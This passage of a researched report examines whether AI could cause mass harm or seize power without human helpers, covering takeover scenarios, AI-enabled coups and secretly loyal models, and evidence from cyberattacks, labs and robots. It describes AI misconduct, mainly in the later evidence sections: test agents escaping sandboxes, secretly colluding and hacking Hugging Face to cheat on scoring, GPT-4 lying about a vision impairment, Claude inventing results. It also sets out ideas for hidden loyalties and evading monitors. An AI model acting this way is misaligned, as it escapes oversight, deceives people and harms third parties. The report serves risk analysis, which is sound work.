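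Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a few coerced people or willing defectors would become important to a takeover. An AI could hardly threaten tens of millions of workers individually, and they could stop it by refusing to work, but it might be able to bribe, watch or frighten a few hundred.

### The speed of building

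Turchin estimates that the robotic economy might take around a year to build, with chip factories as the main difficulty. He doesn't show how he reached that figure, although he says the robotic infrastructure would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy.

Suppose the AI begins with 10,000 humanoid robots, which is within the range Cotra thinks manufacturers now produce, and needs 100 million, which takes a little over 13 doublings. To finish in a year, the robots would have to double their number about every four weeks while also expanding the mines and factories that supply their parts. If they doubled it every year, they would need a little over 13 years. Lee separately estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots.

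Lee bases his caution partly on the company Starship, whose delivery robots seemed to work well six years before the conversation. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Starship's experience may overstate the delay for an AI that controlled a country, because the AI wouldn't have to make a profit or wait for permits. It would still have to repair its machines, though, and Lee points out that a robot is of little use if a motor in its elbow fails every week. Cotra replies that today's humanoid robots are probably limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, better software could quickly make existing machines useful, but the other 99,990,000 would still have to be built.

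### Trial and error

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that physical experiments would slow an AI down. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if a fraction *f* of a project can't go any faster and the AI speeds up the rest *s* times, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

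1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

Even an infinitely fast thinker can't speed up a project by more than a factor of 1/*f*, where *f* is the share of the original time that faster thinking can't shorten. If a tenth of the original time is spent waiting for experiments, the project can go at most ten times as fast.

They answer that a clever enough AI would reduce *f* itself. It could find the result in existing data, run many tests at once, build faster laboratory equipment, or design a device that works whichever way an uncertain fact turns out. They cite the Human Genome Project, in which scientists used improved methods to map most of the genome in the last two years. But those methods arrived late, and the project still took 13 years instead of the planned 15. An AI might have found those methods sooner, but the example doesn't show how much sooner.

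Albert Einstein is their other main example. Astronomers did not test general relativity on new data until the solar eclipse of May 1919, but the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so a careful thinker could have accepted it without waiting. But Einstein was explaining measurements that other people had already made. Someone designing a new kind of factory needs to know how it will break down, and there may be no measurements of that until somebody builds one.

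In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) comes to a similar conclusion about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He grants that these techniques could greatly speed up research, but doubts that they would make self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

### Who would notice

A slow plan gives people more time to discover it. Kraus objects that in the story of Sable, a terrible plague lasts for years and nobody suspects an AI, while intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers. He finds this unrealistic now and even less plausible in a world that already has AIs as capable as Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they made the story slow so that readers could follow it, and that a real AI might become superintelligent much faster.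 That would leave less time for detection, but the argument would then depend even more on rapid invention.

Turchin is more open about the danger to the AI. He says the country would be most vulnerable to foreign attack while the robots were being built, and that an economy of that size would be hard to hide, even underground.

Other AIs might also be an obstacle. Kraus expects that billions of humans, and perhaps billions of capable AI agents, would want to stop any single AI from taking over. Karnofsky says such a balance of power wouldn't help if the AIs shared goals opposed to ours and worked together. Yudkowsky and Soares think they would work together, because we wouldn't know how to keep any of them on our side. Kraus replies that AIs may be easier to control than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and that imperfect control might still prevent widespread collusion. Even a billion AIs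 would protect us only if enough of them were reliable.

Karnofsky's main scenario largely avoids the problem of hiding the construction. He expects companies to profit from creating huge numbers of AIs, and perhaps from letting them operate robots and military equipment. The AIs would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning. Every factory could be legal and visible, so the AIs would have to hide only their intentions. Kraus suggests using cheap language models to check an AI's memory, messages and other output for signs of malice. This could expose such a plan if the models doing the checking were not part of it.

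## The view that AI removes the need for willing followers

Writers who hold a third view worry more about an AI that does what it is told than about one that pursues its own goal and uses people as tools, as in most of the scenarios so far. They think the main danger is that one person or a small group could use AI to do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, and would then no longer need those people's consent. Amodei shares this worry. The Decoder reported that his main concern about fully autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else cooperating.

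Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They accept that such AI was far beyond what existed when they wrote, and they make no claim about how many people would want to seize power.

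The argument about coups matters here because a ruler who can govern without anyone's help could also kill without help. But many coups involve no bloodshed, and such a ruler would still have to want to kill. Davidson and colleagues mention atrocities only briefly.

### Why rulers have needed followers

Even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy and a large workforce to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse.

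Surprisingly few soldiers have to actively take part in a coup. According to Davidson and colleagues, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They succeeded because the rest of the army did not stop them. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson explained this with an idea from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, and they want to be on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. The plotters take over a radio station and announce that they have won. If nobody contradicts them, everyone starts to behave as if it were true, including soldiers who would have preferred the old government. *The Law of Constitutional Capture* gives a similar account of legal systems, in which officials follow the rules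 about who is in charge because they expect other officials to follow them.

A coup therefore needs a few people to act and many more to go along with it. Those who go along can change their minds. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are usually loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

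Mass killing by a government usually takes more active help than a coup. People have to find, guard and kill the victims, often for months, whereas a coup can succeed if most soldiers stay in their barracks.

### How AI could replace them

Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that could free a leader from this dependence. The simplest is AI that is openly loyal to the person in charge. They imagine an army that buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The manufacturer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The head of state can reasonably argue that the robots should obey him, since he commands the armed forces and today's military AI follows instructions, leaving human operators to check that the instructions are legal. Later he gives an illegal order, and the robots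 carry it out.

Human supporters also expect rewards, and a leader who stops providing them may lose their support. Once in power, a ruler with loyal AI could replace striking workers and eventually the allies who helped him win. Davidson and colleagues add that a government able to raise its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered.

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this. He would replace his researchers with AI systems that obeyed him, then have those systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, eventually to weapons that the company's AI designed and an army bought. The plan would not require the agreement of the generals or the company's remaining employees.

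Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it, but Davidson and colleagues concede that such deception is still basic and easy to discover. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a company would also risk somebody testing an old model years later and exposing the plot. The company would have to keep control of hundreds of different military systems, since an army would not consist of copies of one robot. A president could avoid most of these difficulties by publicly demanding obedient machines.

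The remaining possibility is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch, a research organisation, that the largest AI company will have enough hardware by 2030 for about 10²³ arithmetic operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. Karnofsky made a similar calculation for AIs that worked together against humanity, but here the copies work for whoever controls them. That person could have them design and build weapons in secret, or hack into robots that the army already owned.

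Exclusive access to AI would do the most to weaken the argument that somebody will reveal the plan. A plan is much more likely to stay secret if ten helpers know about it than if 1,000 do, and AI could do the work of the other 990, as long as it did not expose the plan itself.

### When people refused, and when they did not

Davidson and colleagues call people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders "a crucial check on power". The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 supports their view. Senior officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered around it. The KGB, the Soviet security service, planned to storm the building with its special forces unit Alpha. Alpha's officers expected a massacre and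 would not go ahead. Several army commanders also held back, and the coup collapsed the next day. Three young men had died in a clash with armoured vehicles, but an assault through the crowd could have killed far more.

Conscience may not be the whole explanation. Much of the evidence comes from the officers themselves, who had good reason to present themselves well after the coup failed. Alpha had also helped storm the television tower in Vilnius seven months earlier, when 14 civilians died. In Moscow, the officers could see that the plotters might lose, and Singh's theory predicts that soldiers will hesitate in that situation whatever they think of the order.

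Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 supports keeping human judgement in a chain of command, but it is weak evidence that people will refuse to take part in violence. On 26 September he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov thought a real attack would involve many more, and he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. But nobody had ordered Petrov to kill anyone, and he had no authority to launch missiles himself. His superiors might also have doubted the warning.

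Refusal can also fail because the leader needs only one willing person. Davidson and colleagues cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and so did his deputy, but the next official in line carried out the order.

Reserve Police Battalion 101 shows how little refusal may achieve. Christopher Browning reconstructed its history in *Ordinary Men* (1992), mainly from postwar interrogations of its members. The battalion had about 500 men, most of them middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to round up the Jews of Józefów in occupied Poland and shoot the women, children and old people. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen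 stepped forward. Others dropped out or avoided shooting during the day, but Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent of the men called on to shoot kept doing so. They killed about 1,500 people. The battalion eventually helped to shoot at least 83,000 people or deport them to death camps.

These men were knowing helpers, and Trapp's offer meant they could not plausibly claim that they were coerced that morning. Browning attributes much of the killing to conformity, while Daniel Goldhagen, another historian, argues that the men killed because they hated Jews. On either account, the refusals did not stop the massacre, because the men who refused were easy to replace.

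Refusal saved lives in Moscow because the plotters had few other reliable units and little time to find one. Robot soldiers would remove the need to find willing units. But a government that already has units willing to kill, like Battalion 101, can kill on an enormous scale without robots, so the argument of Davidson and colleagues matters most where soldiers and officials would otherwise refuse, as they might in an established democracy.

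### Slow armies and rival AIs

The argument would be much weaker if armies automated slowly. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious, but think competition between countries, especially the United States and China, will push them to adopt autonomous weapons, and that a war scare could lead them to cut corners. A whole army would not have to be automated, either. Davidson told AXRP that it would be enough if 10 per cent of an AI force were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

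But in a partly automated army, many of the other 90 per cent would be people. Plotters would still need them to stand aside, as the soldiers of Dahomey did in 1967, and soldiers in a mature democracy may be less willing to do so. Slow automation would therefore keep human consent important for longer and give governments more time to prepare, but it doesn't refute the argument. Davidson and colleagues also describe coups without robot soldiers, in which AI helps a president to win elections, watch opponents and find gaps in the law. These coups would need fewer followers, but they would still depend on voters and officials.

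Filan also objected that other people could use AI to stop the plotters. He then suggested that these people might have worse AI than the plotters, and Davidson agreed. Davidson and colleagues expect leading AI development to become concentrated in fewer companies because costs are rising, governments may merge projects, and AI that can do AI research may turn a small lead into a large one. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone will produce as much progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated as previously took three years. If that happened, a rival four months behind might be unable to catch up in time. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that development could become less concentrated, since the number of groups training highly capable models had grown in recent years and rivals might copy or steal the best ones.

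Having equally good AI might not help the opposition if the government owned the robots. Parliament could ask its own AI for advice, but it could not install that AI in the army's machines or give it the legal powers of a ministry. For access to AI to help, the opposition would also need some control over how the government used its own AI.

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful AI among several independent groups, such as company boards, auditors and legislatures. But each additional group with access to dangerous capabilities might misuse them. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a critique of the document Anthropic wrote to guide its AI model Claude, argues that the document guards against concentrated power but largely dismisses the dangers of decentralisation. Davidson's suggestion of using two companies is a middle course. One company's AI could control a robot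 while the other's could shut it down, so a coup would require compromising both.

### Machines that refuse

Developers could also build AI to refuse unlawful orders, which is one of the main remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose. Such an AI might be more dependable than the men of Battalion 101, because it would not be trying to keep its comrades' respect. But whoever controlled its training could remove this safeguard, and a commander might bypass it by giving the AI false information or using a legal loophole.

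Copies of the same model would also tend to make the same mistake. If each of 100 soldiers independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will. If 100 robots run the same software and always respond alike, that chance is 5 per cent. This uniformity could also benefit the public, because if one robot reliably refused an order, all of them would.

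Filan hoped that plotters would be deterred by the risk that an AI trained to be secretly loyal to them might have goals of its own. Davidson was not convinced, because a company that already considered its AI safe enough to sell would probably not worry much more after making it loyal. He accepted that such fears might discourage a company from rushing its AI into the army. Davidson and colleagues think that if the plotters were wrong about their AI's loyalty, a coup could succeed until the AI took power from the plotters.

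Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". He reached it partly by supposing two uncertain steps, each with a chance of about 40 per cent, which together give 16 per cent. He wondered whether the total should be higher because companies and presidents offer separate routes to a coup. The estimate is best read as a sign that he takes the danger seriously.

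### Fewer people, more blame for each

If one person orders a robot army to kill a hundred people, it is easier to say who is to blame than if 500 policemen had done the shooting. The person who gives the order controls whether the killing happens and knows what it is for, so he meets both of the usual conditions for moral responsibility. He can't point to subordinates who could have refused, and there are fewer people who might share the blame. He isn't excused by the fact that the machines do more of the physical work than any weapon did in 1942.

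The other people involved may have a better excuse. An engineer who worked on the robots' navigation could be an unwitting helper. An official who approved the robots after experts warned him that they would obey illegal orders looks more like a careless helper, or a knowing one if he understood why the leader wanted them.

Even the leader's knowledge may be less clear than in the simple case. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotters begin by seeking only moderate power. A president might demand loyal AI because he is impatient with officials, and think of using it for a coup only years later. He might also tell the robots to end a protest without saying how. If they kill a hundred protesters, his blame depends partly on whether he expected or ignored that possibility. His legal liability depends on how far the law holds leaders responsible for what their subordinates do.

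Secret loyalties would make guilt harder to prove. The person who ordered them might be entirely to blame, yet investigators might find only a malfunctioning robot and no human witness who knew about the plan. With an openly loyal army, everyone could know who gave the order, but no court could have that person arrested. Judges rely on police officers to enforce their decisions, and by then the police might be machines that obeyed the accused.

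## Evidence on what AI can do without human hands

How many people a harmful project still needs depends on the kind of work. AI has come closest to working without people in computer intrusion, because an intruder can reach everything it needs through a network. Experiments, deliveries and repairs involve physical work, and the evidence about them is thinner and often older.

### A spying campaign and its operators

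In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its model Claude to break into organisations and steal information. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

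Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. Before the attacks, people chose the targets, built the system that ran Claude, and misled the model about the purpose of the work. During the attacks, they approved the main steps and decided what to take. In a shorter account, Anthropic counted "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each campaign.

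The full account includes two examples of how the work was divided. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time was therefore between 1 and 14 per cent. But time is a poor measure of how much a project depends on people. Picking the target may take a person only a minute, yet it determines who gets hurt. If the operators had refused at that point, Claude would not have done its share either.

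Security specialists questioned the account soon after it appeared. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that it made bold claims without verifiable evidence, and the researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it gave defenders no technical traces to look for. Anthropic also did not explain how it turned such different kinds of work into a single percentage. It pointed to the campaign's speed, which peaked at several requests a second. That is good evidence that nobody was typing each instruction, but it doesn't show how much of the success was due to the model and how much to the standard hacking tools it was running.

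Claude's errors were one reason people stayed involved. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The figures may leave some people out, because Anthropic did not say how many operators there were and found signs that they had passed their access on to other teams after the first intrusions. The operators knew they were spying, so the case is evidence that AI can reduce the number of knowing helpers needed, but not that it can replace all of them.

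### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could attack software. Some of the agents got out of their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in had no human operators. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

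OpenAI gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. They had misunderstood the scoring, and the attack did not improve their results.

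Several human choices led up to this. OpenAI designed a test that required agents to attack software, and ran it with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the stronger safeguards would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The company had also unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. During earlier training, OpenAI had rewarded some agents that cheated, which may have made cheating more likely.

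OpenAI also missed chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report showed that the company had missed, and failed to act on, several warnings. OpenAI's own security alert came only on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in.

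The three outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. The company could remove confidential information from their report, but they wrote that they had disclosed any important removals. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so they could not check the company's account of the earlier warnings. They did read the agents' own records, which makes the number of participants fairly reliable.

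That number weakens the argument that a large plot will leak. Seven hundred is several times the number of Aum Shinrikyo members whom prosecutors charged, yet more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. An AI that needs many workers for a digital task may be able to recruit other AIs. Agents are more exposed than human conspirators in one way, because the developer can record and read their reasoning. OpenAI's records contained plenty of evidence against the agents, but nobody acted on it in time.

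Neither this attack nor the GTG-1002 campaign required anyone to carry, mix or repair anything, and neither is known to have hurt anyone physically.

### Beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could guide beginners through laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five exercises that modelled the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had some safety filters switched off.

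Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core exercises, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). People with AI did better on some easier work. In an exercise in keeping cells alive, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the procedures. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that beginners learn some manual skills better by watching than by reading instructions.

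With only nine successes, the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core exercises, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five exercises in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical exercise about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have made little difference or even reduced the chance of success, but it probably did not triple it.

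The trial supports the claim that a beginner with an AI adviser was no substitute for a trained scientist in mid-2025. It also left out much of what a real project would involve. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants did the exercises separately without having to combine them into a finished product. However, a low success rate for each person matters less to someone with many helpers. If each beginner independently has a 6 per cent chance of completing the core exercises, a group of 12 has about an even chance that at least one will. But all 12 would need access to a laboratory, and any of them might reveal the plan.

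### Newer models and skilled helpers

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, re-examined the trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They focused on one of the hardest exercises, in which only 12 of the 77 people with AI had succeeded. The original data suggested that 56 had chosen the right materials, so most seemed to have failed because they were clumsy or inexperienced at lab work.

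The participants' notebooks show that only 29 of them used a workable approach in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. Of the 65 people who did not succeed, 17 never requested any materials, 27 used the wrong materials, four used the right materials with the wrong method, and 17 failed with a workable approach.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models had often given bad advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Newer models might therefore help beginners more than those in the trial did. But they acknowledge that 41 per cent is an upper estimate, because nobody knows how the others would have done with the right approach. The 29 may simply have been better at laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a larger benefit outside the laboratory. In a 2026 study of eight sets of biology tasks done on a computer,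 beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with the internet alone. Nobody will know how much of that advantage carries over to physical work until somebody repeats the trial with newer models.

The trial gives even less information about skilled helpers. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers, which beginners often can't do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that specialists in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. If so, one trained biologist might need fewer colleagues, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario of a couple of assistants with access to a laboratory. No comparable trial has tested that possibility.

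### Automated laboratories and robots

An automated laboratory uses machines for the physical work, so it doesn't depend on a beginner's manual skill. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published an advanced example, AutoDNA, in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. It uses several AI agents to search the scientific literature, design experiments, write the code that operates the equipment and revise the plan after seeing the results. In the newspaper *China Science Daily*, 江 (2026) reported that AutoDNA stored digital information in DNA and read it back correctly, performing 11,382 machine operations (*人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*). In an earlier project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, an AI-driven laboratory carried out more than 36,000 tests in two months. *Scientific American* reported that the laboratory cut the cost of making a protein by about 40 per cent compared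 with a previous benchmark.

Long runs of delicate laboratory work no longer need a person at every step, at least where people have prepared the laboratory. AutoDNA's designers had to integrate its instruments and describe to the AI, in words and code, what each one could do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, finds that most such successes come from limited set-ups of this kind. Language models make the equipment easier to direct, but they "inherit rather than replace" the engineering it requires. An AI that gained control of an automated laboratory could use it only for work the machines there can do, and people would still have to restock and repair it.

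Robots outside laboratories face a similar limit. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories worldwide in 2024, but most repeat a few movements in a space that engineers have arranged for them. Humanoid robots are more flexible in principle. The company Figure said in 2025 that its humanoids had worked at a BMW factory for 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts, but they were repeating the same job. The doubts that Bengio and colleagues reported about household robots rest on evidence up to December 2025, so they may understate what robots could do by late 2026. Still, loading parts in a factory is much easier for a robot than repairing an unfamiliar machine in an abandoned one.

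### Keeping the computers running

An AI that had to survive without people would need working computers, and these break down often. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Software handled almost all of them, and staff had to make a significant effort only three times, but restarting a program after a chip fails doesn't repair the chip.

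Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of how long such a system might last without repairs. Meta traced about 78 per cent of the interruptions, roughly 327, to hardware faults. If each fault permanently removed one chip, half of the chips would be gone after about five years. If each fault removed a whole server with eight chips, half would be gone after about eight months. Many faults are temporary, so the system might last longer if it still had power and cooling.

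In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a container and sank it off the Orkney Islands in Scotland, where they ran for two years with nobody able to touch them. They failed at about an eighth of the rate of comparable servers on land. Computers can run for years without maintenance if people design them for it, but these servers got their electricity from the shore.

Without people, a data centre would probably lose power long before its chips failed. Its backup generators usually have fuel for a few days at most. To run for longer, it needs the grid, where operators have to balance supply with demand, fuel has to keep arriving, and crews have to repair lines after storms. The United States alone employs more than 100,000 people to install and repair power lines, according to its Bureau of Labor Statistics. Solar panels and batteries could keep part of a data centre going for longer. Nobody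 has run a large data centre and its power supply without people, so there is no direct evidence that AI can operate without human maintainers, the last of RAND's four capabilities.

### Could software alone kill a hundred people?

Software can kill many people if it already controls something dangerous. In 2018 and 2019, an automatic control system on the Boeing 737 MAX responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the noses of two aircraft down. Both crashed, killing 346 people in all. The system did this without human help, while the pilots tried to counteract it. But these were accidents, and Boeing had given the software control that an attacker, human or AI, would have to obtain.

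Deaths from cyberattacks are much harder to establish. When hackers disabled the computers of the university hospital in Düsseldorf in 2020, an ambulance had to take a woman to another city, and she died. Prosecutors considered a case of negligent homicide but concluded that she would probably have died anyway. In 2024 an attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, caused long delays. One patient's hospital trust later said that waiting for a test result was one of several factors that contributed to the patient's death.

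Statistics reveal deaths that investigations of individual cases miss. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, of the University of Minnesota, studied American hospitals where criminals had locked the computers and demanded a ransom. They estimated that these attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. About three in every 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally die there, and during an attack about four did. The true total is probably higher, because the study left out everyone with other insurance. The deaths came from many separate attacks over six years, so they do not amount to mass harm in one event or campaign.

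The 2017 WannaCry attack, which spread worldwide, disrupted at least 80 hospital trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments, but a later study found no measurable rise in deaths. The people behind such attacks usually want money. Someone who wanted to kill might do more damage, though WannaCry is a reason not to assume so.

Blackouts are a more plausible route to a hundred deaths. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimate that about 90 more people than usual died in New York City alone when the power failed across much of the north-eastern United States and part of Canada in August 2003. Faulty alarm software at an Ohio power company helped the failure spread, although nobody had attacked it. A winter storm in Texas in February 2021 left millions without power, some for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm and its effects.

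Hackers have also caused blackouts on purpose, but only short ones. In December 2015 they cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours, and there were no known deaths. An AI that needs no human helpers may therefore still have to overcome thousands of people repairing the damage.

A cyberattack that killed a hundred people would combine two kinds of events that have so far happened separately. Hackers have cut off electricity, and long blackouts have killed more than a hundred people, but no publicly known cyberattack has caused a blackout long and widespread enough to kill that many. The idea that software alone could kill millions is conjecture. That would require a far longer collapse of essential services, or unauthorised control of weapons such as nuclear missiles, and there is no public evidence that any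 attacker has come close to either.

| Domain | What people still have to do | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion for human operators (GTG-1002) | Choose targets, set up the system, approve main steps and check results | Fairly firm that AI did much of the work; the exact share is one company's estimate |
| Computer intrusion without operators (Hugging Face) | Nothing during the attack; before it, people built, trained and launched the agents | Firm on what the agents did; less firm on the earlier warnings |
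| Biology with beginners | All of the physical work, and obtaining the laboratory and materials | A randomised trial, but with few successes and mid-2025 models |
| Biology with skilled helpers | Physical work, perhaps by fewer people | Weak; mostly reasoning from other evidence |
| Automated laboratories | Build, connect, stock and repair the equipment | Firm for specific tasks; weak for unfamiliar ones |
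| Varied physical work | Most of it, especially repairs in unfamiliar places | Fairly firm to the end of 2025; less certain for late 2026 |
| Keeping AI running after a collapse | Maintain power, cooling and the supply of parts | Weak; only small or partial tests |
| Killing through software alone | Possibly nothing, if computers already control something dangerous | Firm for small numbers of deaths; conjecture for a deliberate attack that kills hundreds or more |

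## Evidence on whether people would help

An AI agent that needs people for physical work could try to pay, mislead, persuade or threaten them. No researcher could ethically test whether people would help an AI kill, so the evidence comes from cases involving small favours or less serious wrongdoing.

### Paying strangers

The best-known early test dates from 2023, before OpenAI released its model GPT-4. A non-profit called the Alignment Research Center checked whether the model could get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. A worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, asked half-jokingly whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

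The researchers steered GPT-4 a good deal in this test, though people often retell it as though the model had planned everything. The researchers supplied a TaskRabbit account, pointed the model towards using it, and told the model to reason out loud. They also operated the website, because GPT-4 couldn't, but the model came up with the excuse itself. The test therefore shows that a worker may accept a flimsy excuse for a small job, but it is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 could have hired anyone unaided. Agents need less help now, as Luna's recruitment of shop staff in San Francisco shows.

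RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched in February 2026, lets AI agents search for workers, post paid tasks and release the money afterwards. Within two weeks, the site claimed 539,000 registered workers, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar found only 303 public listings. Requesters had marked just 37 as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker, because a requester can close a task whether or not anyone has done it.

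*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 981 listings collected on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of these, 779 were real requests for work rather than adverts or other posts, and the requesters had already cancelled 404 of those 779. Neither study shows how many jobs people did or were paid for. The site seems to have displayed hundreds of tasks at a time, for a claimed workforce of half a million.

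Of the 779 tasks, 48.5 per cent involved physical action. In February, one requester offered ten dollars for photographs of a glacier, and another wanted someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at the door of a club in Barcelona. Others wanted people to phone a public library or follow an Instagram account. The median price was 25 dollars per worker. More suspicious jobs included opening email accounts in bulk, attending job interviews under someone else's name, and finding and approaching a named person in San Francisco.

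It is unclear how many of these requests came from AI agents. Heise online's *Rent a human* reported that humans write some of them and suggested that the sillier tasks were posted to feed the hype about agents. Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* reported that people looking for work had overrun the task board within a week. About a third of the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar studied arrived through channels meant for software, often in rapid bursts, but a person can use those channels too. In May, only 72 of the 779 tasks had a requester labelled as an agent or bot, and those 72 came from 20 account names. The labels are unreliable, since in February the site had labelled nearly every requester as human, including all those that posted through the software channels.

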